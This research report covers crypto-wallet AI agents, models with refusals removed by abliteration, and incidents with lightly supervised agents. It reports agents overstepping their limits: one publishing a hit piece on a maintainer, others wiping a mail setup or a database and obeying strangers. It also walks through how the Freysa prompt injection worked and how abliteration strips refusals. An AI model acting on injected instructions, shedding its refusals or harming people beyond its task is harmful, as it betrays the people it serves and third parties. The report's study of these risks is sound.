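Burt Helm reported in The Information that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released Truth Terminal on X (formerly Twitter) in the spring of 2024. It posted shock humour, memes and musings about existence. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* says Ayrey built it on Meta's Llama 70B and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. The newsletter brainwormsusa gives the version as Llama 3.1, while ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* gives it as Llama 3. Llama 3 fits the timing better, since Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until late July, but both have open weights.

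Ayrey chose what Truth Terminal posted. He told Agnew that he selects among branches of the model's output, picks out the salient parts and steers towards novelty. ChainCatcher also reports that the developer reviewed posts and released some of them, and Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* mentions a person copying the model's replies into Twitter by hand. The blockchain analytics company Arkham (2024) describes the bot as free to tweet autonomously, but Ayrey operated it, so his account deserves more weight.

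Truth Terminal's money came from other people. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, traders who had seen its posts created a memecoin called GOAT, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on attention. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, reports that the total value of GOAT tokens passed $400 million, and that Truth Terminal's 1.93 million were worth $832,000. Traders sent it other tokens too. CryptoRank later valued the whole portfolio at $43 million, but added that Truth Terminal couldn't readily sell the tokens without destroying the projects behind them.

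Truth Terminal couldn't spend any of this itself. Ayrey posted that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* noted that the bot could not sign transactions. According to CryptoRank, a review found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, and he then set up a foundation that could hire a team and buy graphics processors. He said his goal for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". However, Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reported that Ayrey himself sold the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, another memecoin, in a private sale.

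The "first AI millionaire" was an open-weight model, and a person decided both what it said and what happened to its money. The case is better evidence that a bot with no access to money can still cause a great deal of it to change hands if enough people read its posts and buy.

### tee_hee_he

Members of Nous Research and Flashbots, a group that works on Ethereum, built tee_hee_he partly in response to Truth Terminal. They argued that followers could not know whether a person was behind such an account. Even a developer who promised not to interfere would have the password. They therefore designed an agent whose Twitter account and Ethereum key no person could use, and launched it on 29 October 2024.

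The Ethereum key was easy to set up because a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can generate one and keep it. Most of the work went into the Twitter account.

1. The makers gave the program an email address and password. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated inside the TEE.
2. It logged in to Twitter, changed that password too, linked the account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
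3. It gave itself permission to post through Twitter's interface for software, which it then did every 30 minutes.
4. As soon as it had reset the password, the hardware produced a signed certificate, called an attestation, containing the account's name and a fingerprint of the software. Anyone could compare the fingerprint with the published code.

The attestation shows which program has the account, but it can't show that the posts are free of human influence, since people wrote the program. At first, outsiders also had to take some of this on trust, because Nous Research's announcement had the word "TODO" in several places where it should have linked to the files. Phala, which made the framework the agent ran on, later published links and instructions, but conceded that outsiders couldn't yet rebuild the whole system image exactly from its source.

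The makers also kept ways to recover the account or stop the agent. Seven days after the launch, the program would print the account's login details so that a person could recover it. The makers said they could also switch off the one machine the program ran on at any time. The language model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its requests through OpenRouter, and the makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. Whoever owned the OpenRouter account could presumably have closed it and left the agent with no model. Nous Research doesn't name the model in its announcement, but the company releases open-weight models, so the agent may well have used one.

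Neither Nous Research nor Phala reports any payment by the agent. Its first tweet gave its wallet address, according to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*, and a stranger created a memecoin called TEE 34 minutes after the makers announced the project. That night, the token's price implied a total value of $45 million. The makers denied any connection with the token. Phala claims that the attestation makes their denial easy to verify, but an attestation covers only the program, not what the makers or their friends did with their own wallets.

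### Freysa

Freysa's makers launched the agent on 22 November 2024 as a public game in which people paid in ether to send it messages and try to talk it into giving away its money. They prompted it to guard a prize pool and gave it a tool that would transfer the whole pool to the sender. The price of a message rose to $444.36 by the end of the game.

Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, found what appears to be the winning message in the site's source code. It imitated the start of a new session with new rules. The rules redefined the "approveTransfer" tool as the one for accepting money and told the model to output only a tool call. The player then offered to contribute $100. The model called "approveTransfer", which sent the pool to the player.

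The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports 482 attempts by 195 players to get the agent to send them its money. Freysa refused in 481 of them (99.8%) but still lost everything, because one mistake was enough and nobody had to approve the transfer. An agent that handles somebody's savings and reads messages from strangers has the same problem, although Freysa's players at least knew the odds because the prompt and code were public.

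OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes Freysa's payout as an unauthorised release of funds. That is misleading, because the point of the game was to persuade the agent to pay out. The makers did let a model decide whether to release the money, but only for a fixed prize and under rules they had chosen.

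Willison doesn't name the model or say who else could have used the key. In The Block's interview with the agent, *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the agent's output described blockchains as "my only path to sovereign currency" because the agent lacked human identification. This is accurate about blockchains, but it is also what one would expect from a character written for a crypto game.

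### Wallets become a standard tool

Setting up an agent with a wallet soon stopped requiring special engineering. Shaw Walters led the crypto project ai16z, whose open-source scaffold became known as ElizaOS. It works with both open and closed models and has add-ons for holding keys and trading tokens. An ElizaOS agent can use any of the arrangements described above, from proposing payments to signing them with a key in a TEE, so knowing that an agent runs on ElizaOS isn't enough to tell which one its owner chose.

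In February 2026 Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, introduced a tool to "give any agent a wallet". Molly White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a joke prompt telling the agents to send her all their assets. The message that beat Freysa worked in much the same way.

### Lobstar Wilde

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by pashpashpash, is the clearest account of an ordinary user giving an agent money to spend. For weeks in early 2026 the writer, an engineer who builds agents, ran one called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw with no access to money or other people. The writer decided that "harmless is boring" and gave it a wallet with $50,000 in Solana's currency, a Twitter account, access to trading services and the instruction to be itself and have fun.

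Strangers created a Lobstar memecoin and gave the agent 5% of all the tokens, plus a fee from every trade. Without anyone approving the payments, the agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to someone who had begged for money in its Twitter replies, and mocked them in public.

One morning the owner discovered that the agent had been stuck for over six hours. Its transcript contained a tool call with a name longer than the model provider allowed. Every new request included that transcript, so the provider rejected them all. The owner started a new session, which kept the agent's files but not its conversation, and told the agent to catch up by reading the old logs. The agent picked up its habit of paying beggars again from the logs, but it didn't learn that it already owned 52 million Lobstar tokens, because it had never written this down.

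Then someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought around $300 of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It took all 52 million for the purchase and sent every one, worth roughly $450,000 on paper. (The recipient could hardly have sold 5% of a memecoin at that price.)

When an agent's wallet balance is the only limit on its spending, anyone who sends it money raises that limit. This agent could therefore lose more than the $50,000 its owner had put in, which the owner might reasonably have thought was the maximum. A cap of, say, $1,000 per payment would have stopped this transfer and allowed nearly everything else the agent had been doing.

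The owner wasn't discouraged. By the end of the day, the agent had paid strangers $500 each for errands such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial without a phone. Its wallet held over $300,000, largely because the mistake had drawn attention, which brought in trading fees. Those fees are also a reason for some caution about the story, since its author's agent earned money whenever people found it entertaining. One reader commented that it looked like a new playbook for crypto scams.

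The owner doesn't name the model, but it was probably Claude, a closed model. The error message mentions a "tool_use" block, which is the term in Anthropic's interface, although other providers copy that format.

### Agents that have to earn their keep

Automaton is an open-source template from Sigil Wen's company Conway for agents that stop running when they run out of money. According to Bankless, a crypto publication, the agent's heartbeat checks its wallet along with its tasks, and the agent uses less when the balance is low. The agent can buy computing power without a person opening an account or approving the purchase. It pays through x402, a protocol in which a seller's server quotes a price, the agent sends the money and the server delivers. Bankless was uneasy that the agent was designed to survive instead of to finish a task.

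In TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an interview summary, Wen claims that thousands of automatons were already contacting GitHub to check for updates. Such a check shows that a copy of the program was running, but not that it earned anything or covered its own costs. One person can also start many copies, as happened on Moltbook. The digest's heading for this part mentions "a maxed credit card", so a person was apparently still providing some of the money.

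EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* goes further and claims that "sovereign" agents, which earn and spend money without human approval, already exist. Its main example, an agent that runs a newsletter, is hypothetical. Its real example is Sovra, a cartoonist agent that EigenCloud built. EigenCloud promotes such agents, so it is not a neutral judge of how independent Sovra is.

Whether an agent can earn its own living may turn out to matter less, because running one on an open model now costs so little. The input for 48 checks a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs 72 cents. At that rate, the $50,000 that Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde each received would last 190 years, not counting the server or the model's output. Waiting for an agent's money to run out is therefore an unreliable way to stop it, particularly since anyone who knows the wallet's address can send more.

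An automaton can upgrade its own model, so the template doesn't show whether the weights are open. An owner who runs the program on an ordinary machine can still read the key or shut the program down, even though the automaton acts without approvals.

### Counting agents on the ledger

Every payment is recorded on a public ledger. The simplest way to estimate how many agents spend money without a person involved is to count registered agents, but a registration doesn't show that an agent is running, let alone unsupervised. RNWY's *Mr. Tee*, an agent's profile in an online directory, advertises more than 100,000 registered agents. RNWY flags Mr. Tee itself for "elevated sybil patterns", signs that one person may be behind many accounts.

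A more careful study could look at the timing of payments from known agents' addresses, as Ning Li did with posts on Moltbook. It would have the same weakness, since traders have used simple bots with no language model for years. The signature on the ledger is also the same whether the agent chose the payment, its owner told it to pay, or the owner signed by hand with the agent's key. Counting attestations from TEEs would avoid part of this problem, since they can prove that a key belongs to a particular program, but it would miss agents like Lobstar Wilde, whose owners simply leave them alone.

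### How much of this was promotion?

| Agent | Model | Who could sign payments | Who approved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Llama 70B, open-weight | Ayrey | Ayrey |
| tee_hee_he | Not named, hosted | Only the program | Nobody |
| Freysa | Not named | The program, perhaps also its makers | Nobody |
| Lobstar Wilde | Not named, probably Claude | The agent, presumably also its owner | Nobody |
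| Automaton | Varies by copy | The agent, usually also its operator | Nobody, by design |

Much of the independence claimed for these agents was exaggerated. Holders of an agent's memecoin gain if the public believes the agent is independent, and in two of these cases strangers launched a coin within days or even minutes. CryptoRank claims that people control the wallets of all AI agents. That fits Truth Terminal, but it is too sweeping. Unless the TEE was faulty, no person could spend tee_hee_he's money, and its makers went to considerable trouble to lock themselves out.

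They are also the only people here who clearly did so, though they kept a power switch and got the Twitter account back after a week. The other owners could have stepped in but mostly didn't. Lobstar Wilde's owner could have stopped the agent with a Telegram message if anyone had been checking its payments. That case is better evidence of how people run agents than the hardware experiment, because it required no special equipment, only a bored owner who could afford to lose the money.

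None of these cases clearly involves an agent that ran on an open-weight model and controlled a wallet. The only agent that certainly ran on an open-weight model was also the most closely supervised. The lack of clear cases is more likely due to incomplete records than to a technical obstacle, since an OpenClaw user can switch from Claude to an open model by changing one setting, and the wallet will still work.

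## Who uses models with refusals removed, and do they run them as agents?

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored versions of popular open-weight models, which seldom refuse requests, and their combined downloads run to tens of millions. Researchers have mostly found them used for sexual roleplay and unrestricted chat, with some criminal use. The main studies count models, downloads and chat services, but none measures how often people run these models as agents. In tests, the models do work as agents. But ordinary open models already carry out many harmful tasks when given tools, so removing refusals may change less for an agent than for a chatbot.

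### From community fine-tunes to automated tools

Late in a language model's training, its developer teaches it to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of how to respond to them. A model that never had this training is uncensored from the start. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, dates the first ones on Hugging Face to March 2022. One was GPT-J-6B, which later reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

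In 2023 hobbyists began making uncensored versions of models that refused requests. They mostly used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, in this case on examples without refusals. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored was an early example. Lin and colleagues count 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

Abliteration, a method for removing refusals that appeared in 2024, needs no further training. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers. Researchers found that in many chat models, requests the model is about to refuse shift those numbers in one characteristic direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that shift. The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy, and users don't have to trick it with prompts in every conversation.

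Removing refusals took some expertise at first. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), an automated tool can now do it in as little as a few minutes. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the tool had 17,800 stars on GitHub by mid-April, most of them gained since February. Stars measure attention to the tool, and people can use an uncensored model without making one.

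Orr's company, Alice, used the tool on six models and gave the original and altered versions 110 dangerous prompts. The originals consistently refused, while the altered versions complied with 96–100% of the prompts. Alice sells AI security services, so it has an interest in alarming results, but other tests also found that altered models comply more often.

### What the edit costs

Abliteration only slightly lowers scores on ordinary knowledge tests. One of the most downloaded abliterated models, a version of Qwen3.5-27B, scored 83.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to medicine, compared with 84.4% for the original. The score fell further on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer to each question is wrong, from 40.3% to 34.5%. The reason isn't clear, but abliteration may make a model more likely to agree in general, and so more likely to repeat common misconceptions.

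An abliterated model can score well on exams and still behave differently from the original. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two abliterated models with their originals on a task that none of them refused. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read the same analysts' briefs and debate, and predicted whether a Polish share would rise or fall. Across 21,600 decisions, the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3.

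Fafuła registered this prediction about optimism before collecting the data. The other differences are more tentative. The abliterated Gemma gave slightly lower confidence figures than the original, while the abliterated Qwen gave higher ones. The original Qwen chose a time horizon of one week about 95% of the time, and the abliterated version chose it about 55% of the time. None of the models had any skill at picking shares.

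This is a draft by one independent researcher. It covers two model families, with abliterated versions made by one person, over 18 weeks in which the Polish market mostly rose. Still, swapping an uncensored model into an agent that handles money may change its decisions even on innocent questions.

### How many models and downloads

Counts of uncensored models differ mainly because researchers define "uncensored" differently. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, searched Hugging Face for model names ending in "abliterated". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched names, tags and descriptions for a much longer list of keywords. Lin and colleagues traced the models and training data each model was built from, and used a graph-based classifier to label the rest.

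| Count | What it covers | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 | Models named "abliterated" | October 2024 | Lermen and colleagues |
| 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | Early 2025 | Lin and colleagues |
| 8,608 | Repositories with keywords that suggest removed safeguards | September 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | May 2026 | NPR |

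Only the first and last rows count roughly the same thing. NPR reports about 600 abliterated models for 2024, so the number grew about tenfold in two years or less.

The two larger counts probably both overstate the number of distinct models with refusals removed. The keywords in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* include "roleplay", which a model can be good at with its refusals intact. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, 8,647 (about 75%) are compressed copies of other models, mostly quantised ones. A popular uncensored model may therefore be counted a dozen times, in sizes for different graphics cards.

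*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested whether modified models actually refuse less, by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, all small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Without one small DeepSeek model, which complied with 39%, the unmodified average would have been about 14%. These figures count partial answers as compliance. GPT-5 graded the answers, but its grades matched a human's on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

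Size made no consistent difference to how often the modified models complied. Some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, so home users don't need expensive hardware to run a model that rarely refuses. The most common size in the whole collection was about 8 billion parameters, which an ordinary gaming computer can run.

The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million, and Hugging Face hosted over two million models at the time. Twenty accounts supplied nearly 86% of the downloads of uncensored models. The largest account seems to belong to one person who converts other people's models into convenient formats.

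### Why a download is not a user

The abliterated Qwen3.5-27B has been downloaded about 216,000 times, but it isn't clear by how many people. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone who rents a new server every weekend may download the model each time. It also isn't clear whether the figure covers the past month or all time, because Hugging Face shows both.

Download counts can also understate use. Muah.AI, an erotic roleplay service in the study by Lin and colleagues, has over 14,000 active users and runs renamed copies of two uncensored models, each of which it needed to download only once. People also get models from sites other than Hugging Face. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other sites.

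In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, repositories labelled as quantised make up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads. Home users mostly run quantised copies, so if they were behind most of the downloads, the quantised share should be larger. Developers and rented machines may be downloading the full files repeatedly. Or the labels may be wrong, since the study inferred them from names and tags without opening the files.

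### What people use them for

Sexual roleplay is the best-documented use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that offered at least one uncensored model. Of these, 37 provided sexual roleplay, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories (some provided more than one). This fits the large share of roleplay in open-weight traffic on OpenRouter, but the search method also favoured sexual services, because two of the seven directories they searched list only adult chatbots.

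On GitHub, the same researchers found 229 open-source applications that used an uncensored model. Most were harmless programs for local use, such as chat, document processing and voice assistants, and 14 were for sexual roleplay or stories. But the researchers also count Mistral 7B as uncensored because it has no built-in moderation. It is the most popular model in their collection, with 20 million downloads, and some developers may have chosen it without thinking about refusals.

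Some people use uncensored models for crime, though the evidence is thin. Among 16,106 listings from three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 that involved such models. Most advertised services for malicious code, hacking or erotic roleplay. In the others, experienced users explained how to set up a model at home instead of paying for one. The true number may be higher, because the search depended on sellers naming the model, which they have little reason to do.

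NPR reports that several X users said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. It also describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, and someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. NPR calls this evidence anecdotal, and people in such forums may exaggerate.

Many users have better reasons for choosing these models. Models that refuse harmful requests also refuse some innocent ones, and security researchers need answers that look dangerous out of context. The police may use an altered model to simulate an attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool for removing refusals, told NPR that he objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable. Running a model on their own machine also lets users keep their conversations private, whether they ask about something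 embarrassing or something criminal.

SentinelLABS found 201 public Ollama servers, about 0.1% of the hosts it observed, running standard prompts for uncensored output. Such a prompt tells a model to ignore its safeguards but doesn't change its weights, and a server with an abliterated model doesn't need one. The figure therefore isn't a count of uncensored models on public servers. The scan also didn't show whether any of the 201 servers was connected to an agent.

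### Signs of use in agents

Agent traffic on OpenRouter shows almost nothing about uncensored models because the service offers hardly any. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. In late 2026, none of the top ten models for OpenClaw or Hermes Agent was a community model with its refusals removed. People who want such a model mostly have to run it themselves, so no router records their use.

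Model descriptions don't show whether people run these models as agents either. Lin and colleagues sorted the functions that developers advertise into ten types. Sexual roleplay appears in the descriptions of 3,446 models, unrestricted coding in 807 and offensive cybersecurity in 413. Agent use isn't one of the types, but the researchers were looking for malicious functions, so they wouldn't have recorded a developer's claim of good tool calling. People give coding and hacking work to agents, but they also ask chatbots about both.

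A user can connect OpenClaw to an abliterated model in Ollama as easily as to any other local model. The popular Qwen version has 27 billion parameters, the same as the model NVIDIA recommends for running OpenClaw on a 24 GB graphics card. Some of the people who downloaded it have very likely tried this, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

### Do they still work with tools?

An agent needs a model that can repeatedly produce tool calls in exactly the right format. In Fafuła's experiment, the abliterated models returned valid structured output in all 10,800 of their decisions, without retries. That is encouraging for their use as agents, but each decision was a single reply, with no tools or later steps.

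The abliterated Gemma that Fafuła ran came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats the user's text and the standing instructions for the model. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the results and repeated the run with the original template. Templates commonly format tool descriptions too, so an uncensored model may fail as an agent because of a bad template, even if its weights are fine.

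Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 3.1 models and ran them as agents with simulated email, files and a crypto wallet, along with real web search. On harmless tasks, such as finding a charity's wallet address and sending a donation, the edited models did slightly worse than the originals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test had so few tasks that it could have missed a moderate loss of ability.

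Less careful edits can do more damage. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, suppressed the refusal direction in five open models and gave them harmful requests along with tools. After the edit, Gemma 3 mostly produced nonsense. The share of requests on which a model called any tool rose in some models and fell in others, by roughly 5 to 22 percentage points. It rose from 13.5% to 23% in Command R 7B and fell from 59% to 37% in Qwen3-14B.

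In chat, the same edit, which is meant to reduce refusals, made Qwen3 refuse more often. For four of the five models, the direction the researchers chose also failed a standard check that the edit leaves ordinary replies alone. These results therefore show what a rough attempt does. People who publish uncensored models can try several versions and keep the one that works, so popular downloads are probably better edited.

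*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) says that whether models with refusals removed stay stable over thousands of interactions "remains uncharacterized". An agent that runs 48 times a day would reach a thousand interactions in three weeks. Most uncensored models are also small, and Wang and Huang found that small local models have trouble finishing tasks.

### Harmful tasks: what removing refusals adds

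Lermen and colleagues also gave their agents 28 harmful tasks, including phishing, blackmail and bribing a fictional senator. Llama 3.1 70B refused all 28 when they were put to it as questions in a chat. When given tools, the unmodified model completed 18 and refused seven. After the researchers removed its refusals, it failed or refused two.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Harmful tasks completed, out of 28 |
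|---|---|
| Original, as an agent | 18 |
| Refusals removed, as an agent | 26 |

So the original model already came close to the modified model's result. According to the paper's text, the smaller 8B model completed 18 of the tasks unmodified, but according to a caption, it refused the majority. The tasks were few, the mail and money were simulated, and the agent sometimes judged its own success. The models also date from 2024.

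Gupta and colleagues found the same gap between what models say and what they do in a larger test of unmodified models. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version of each for chat and two for a model with tools. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it left out a required approval. Under normal prompting, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call.

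The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so the wording may explain some of the difference. The researchers didn't execute the calls, and a real system might have rejected some of them. Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions greatly reduced unsafe calls in some models. Gemma 3's rate fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% with the reminders, but even with them Qwen3 made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

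Some current models are less compliant. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks that required a harmful action. The open-weight and "flagship" models in its main group carried out the harm on 70.9–91.6% of tasks without a reasoning stage and on 17.5–51.9% with one. Five proprietary set-ups did so on at most 3.6%. However, three of those five completed no more than 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks, so their low rates of harm came partly from failing to complete tasks.

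Removing refusals should have the largest effect on the models that refuse most, so an open model that refuses four in five harmful tasks should change much more than Llama 3.1 did. None of these tests covers an abliterated version of the large open models that now handle most agent traffic, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Few private users could run an altered copy of such a model at home.

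### Refusing is not the same as being supervised

Whether a model refuses harmful requests is separate from whether anyone supervises it. A security researcher may run an uncensored model in an agent that asks for approval before every command, and check each one carefully because the model won't refuse anything. Someone else may leave an unmodified model to sort their mail overnight with full permissions. The second agent has far less oversight, although its model would refuse to write a phishing email. OpenClaw's permission settings work the same way for both models.

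Refusals also don't prevent most mistakes. An agent can delete the wrong folder while carrying out a request that no model would recognise as harmful. A stricter refusal policy would hardly have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its tokens either, since the agent was only trying to send another small gift.

Supervision protects other people only if the supervisor means well. A fraudster who approves every message before the agent sends it is supervising the agent closely. A model that refuses could get in the fraudster's way, and an uncensored model removes that obstacle. Low oversight mainly adds the risk of unintended harm. An uncensored model therefore counts like any other open-weight model when assessing the claim about high-autonomy, low-oversight deployment, and its downloads are not evidence that people leave it unattended.

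Removing refusals can matter when an unattended agent reads messages from strangers. If an email contains an instruction to forward the owner's passwords, and no person approves the agent's actions, the model's refusal may be the last safeguard. An abliterated model might therefore be easier to exploit. Gupta and colleagues left testing instructions hidden in documents and web pages to later work because their set-up couldn't produce them.

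## What has gone wrong with lightly supervised agents, and which models were behind them?

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, and its owner kept it running for six more days. This is probably the best-documented accident with a user's own agent, but the owner didn't name the model that wrote the attack. Most of the other well-known accidents involved closed or unnamed models. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) document the clearest failures of agents on an open-weight model in *Agents of Chaos*, although they had invited people to provoke the agents.

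### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him on the project's rule that any new code must involve a person who understands the changes. The maintainers introduced the rule because coding agents were sending them so many poor contributions.

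According to Willison, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed it because an AI had clearly written it. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to its blog, where it had published about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's analysis of GitHub records showing when the agent was active. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. That schedule means a program was almost certainly doing the work. As with the posts on Moltbook, though, the timing doesn't show what the owner had told the agent to do.

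The owner came forward anonymously about a week later. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, quotes the owner's account at length. The agent's goal was to find bugs in scientific open-source software, fix them and submit the changes. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The owner told it to schedule reminders for almost everything, including replying to comments. The owner also told it to blog often, so the owner could read about its work instead of getting messages.

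The owner described giving the agent "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent checked with the owner about a comment on its code, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the owner told it to act more professionally.

The virtual machine protected the owner's private files, but it didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent harmed him through a blog and a GitHub account that it was supposed to use. A rule like the one from the Reddit study, "nothing sends without a human", would have stopped the agent from publishing the post on its own.

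Nobody seems to have tricked the model into misbehaving. The file that defined the agent's character described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but also one not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file itself, and the owner didn't know when the line about standing down had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. He cites the speed of the research, its factual errors and the apology the agent later posted as evidence of autonomy. But the owner is anonymous and may have invented the whole account, and there are no logs apart from the activity on GitHub. Someone also created a RATHBUN crypto coin within two hours of the story going viral,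 although Shambaugh suspects that strangers did it. These odds are the judgement of one person, who was the target of the attack, but he presents the evidence against his own view fairly.

Better monitoring wouldn't have ended the episode sooner. Shambaugh noticed the attack immediately and drafted his public reply the same day. The owner also knew about the reaction, but the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh eventually asked the owner to shut it down, and the account then went inactive.

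The owner had switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports the switching. Some of the models may well have had open weights, since an open model led OpenClaw's ranking on OpenRouter the following month. But we can't tell which model was running when the agent wrote the post.

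### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues ran six agents in OpenClaw. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Bau Lab's own page, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, confirms the model for Ash and Quinn and lists Mira as running on Claude.

Each agent had an always-on virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the shell. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The accounts were real, but the most sensitive information in them belonged to an invented person.

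The best-known failure began when a researcher who didn't own Ash told Ash a made-up password and asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole mail setup, asked for confirmation, got it twice and went ahead. This cut Ash off from its mailbox, but the email stayed on the provider's server. The owner had to reinstall everything by hand.

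The agent used the approval step in this case but asked the wrong person, because the model treated whoever was talking to it as entitled to approve. OpenClaw's own approval prompts are less prone to this error because the scaffold decides who receives them, but these agents had no restrictions on their tools.

Strangers got a lot out of the agents in the same way:

- Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person.
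- Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but forwarded the email that contained it.
- A researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where they had been talking, because the account number was the same. In a new private channel it didn't, and it deleted its own memory and instruction files on request.
- Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in a document that the researcher could edit. New rules added later led Ash to remove people from the Discord server and to try to get other agents to shut down.

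Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a request disguised as a system command or a cartoon roleplay, and it also declined to pass hidden instructions to other agents.

The agents on Claude had problems too. Doug and Mira ran shell commands for people who weren't their owners, and their mail server stopped working after a researcher sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. The study can't show whether Kimi K2.5 is less safe than Claude, because the researchers didn't attack the agents equally. Ash alone was a target in more than half of the eleven main cases. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen and didn't try to measure how often.

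*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in tests of four models, all closed. The researchers connected OpenClaw to live Gmail and Stripe (a payment service) accounts and tested 12 harmful scenarios, such as issuing an unauthorised refund. The models carried out the harmful action in 10.0% to 36.7% of attempts. When the researchers first planted false information in the agent's memory, its character files or its stored skills, the average rose to between 64% and 74%. They counted an agent that paused to ask for confirmation as having resisted.

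Much of the danger therefore comes from the files that an agent keeps and reloads every session, whichever model the agent uses. Telling agents to guard these files cut successful tampering from 87% to 5%, but the agents then accepted at most about 13% of harmless updates. An owner who wants an assistant that learns their habits would probably turn this protection off.

*Agents of Chaos* is weaker evidence about unattended agents because people started most of the agents' actions. The agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run at the time. MJ Rathbun, an agent that also ran on OpenClaw and stayed active for 59 hours that February, seems to have had far more thorough instructions for scheduling its own work.

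### Accidents too fast to interrupt

Even an owner who is watching an agent can be too slow to stop it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

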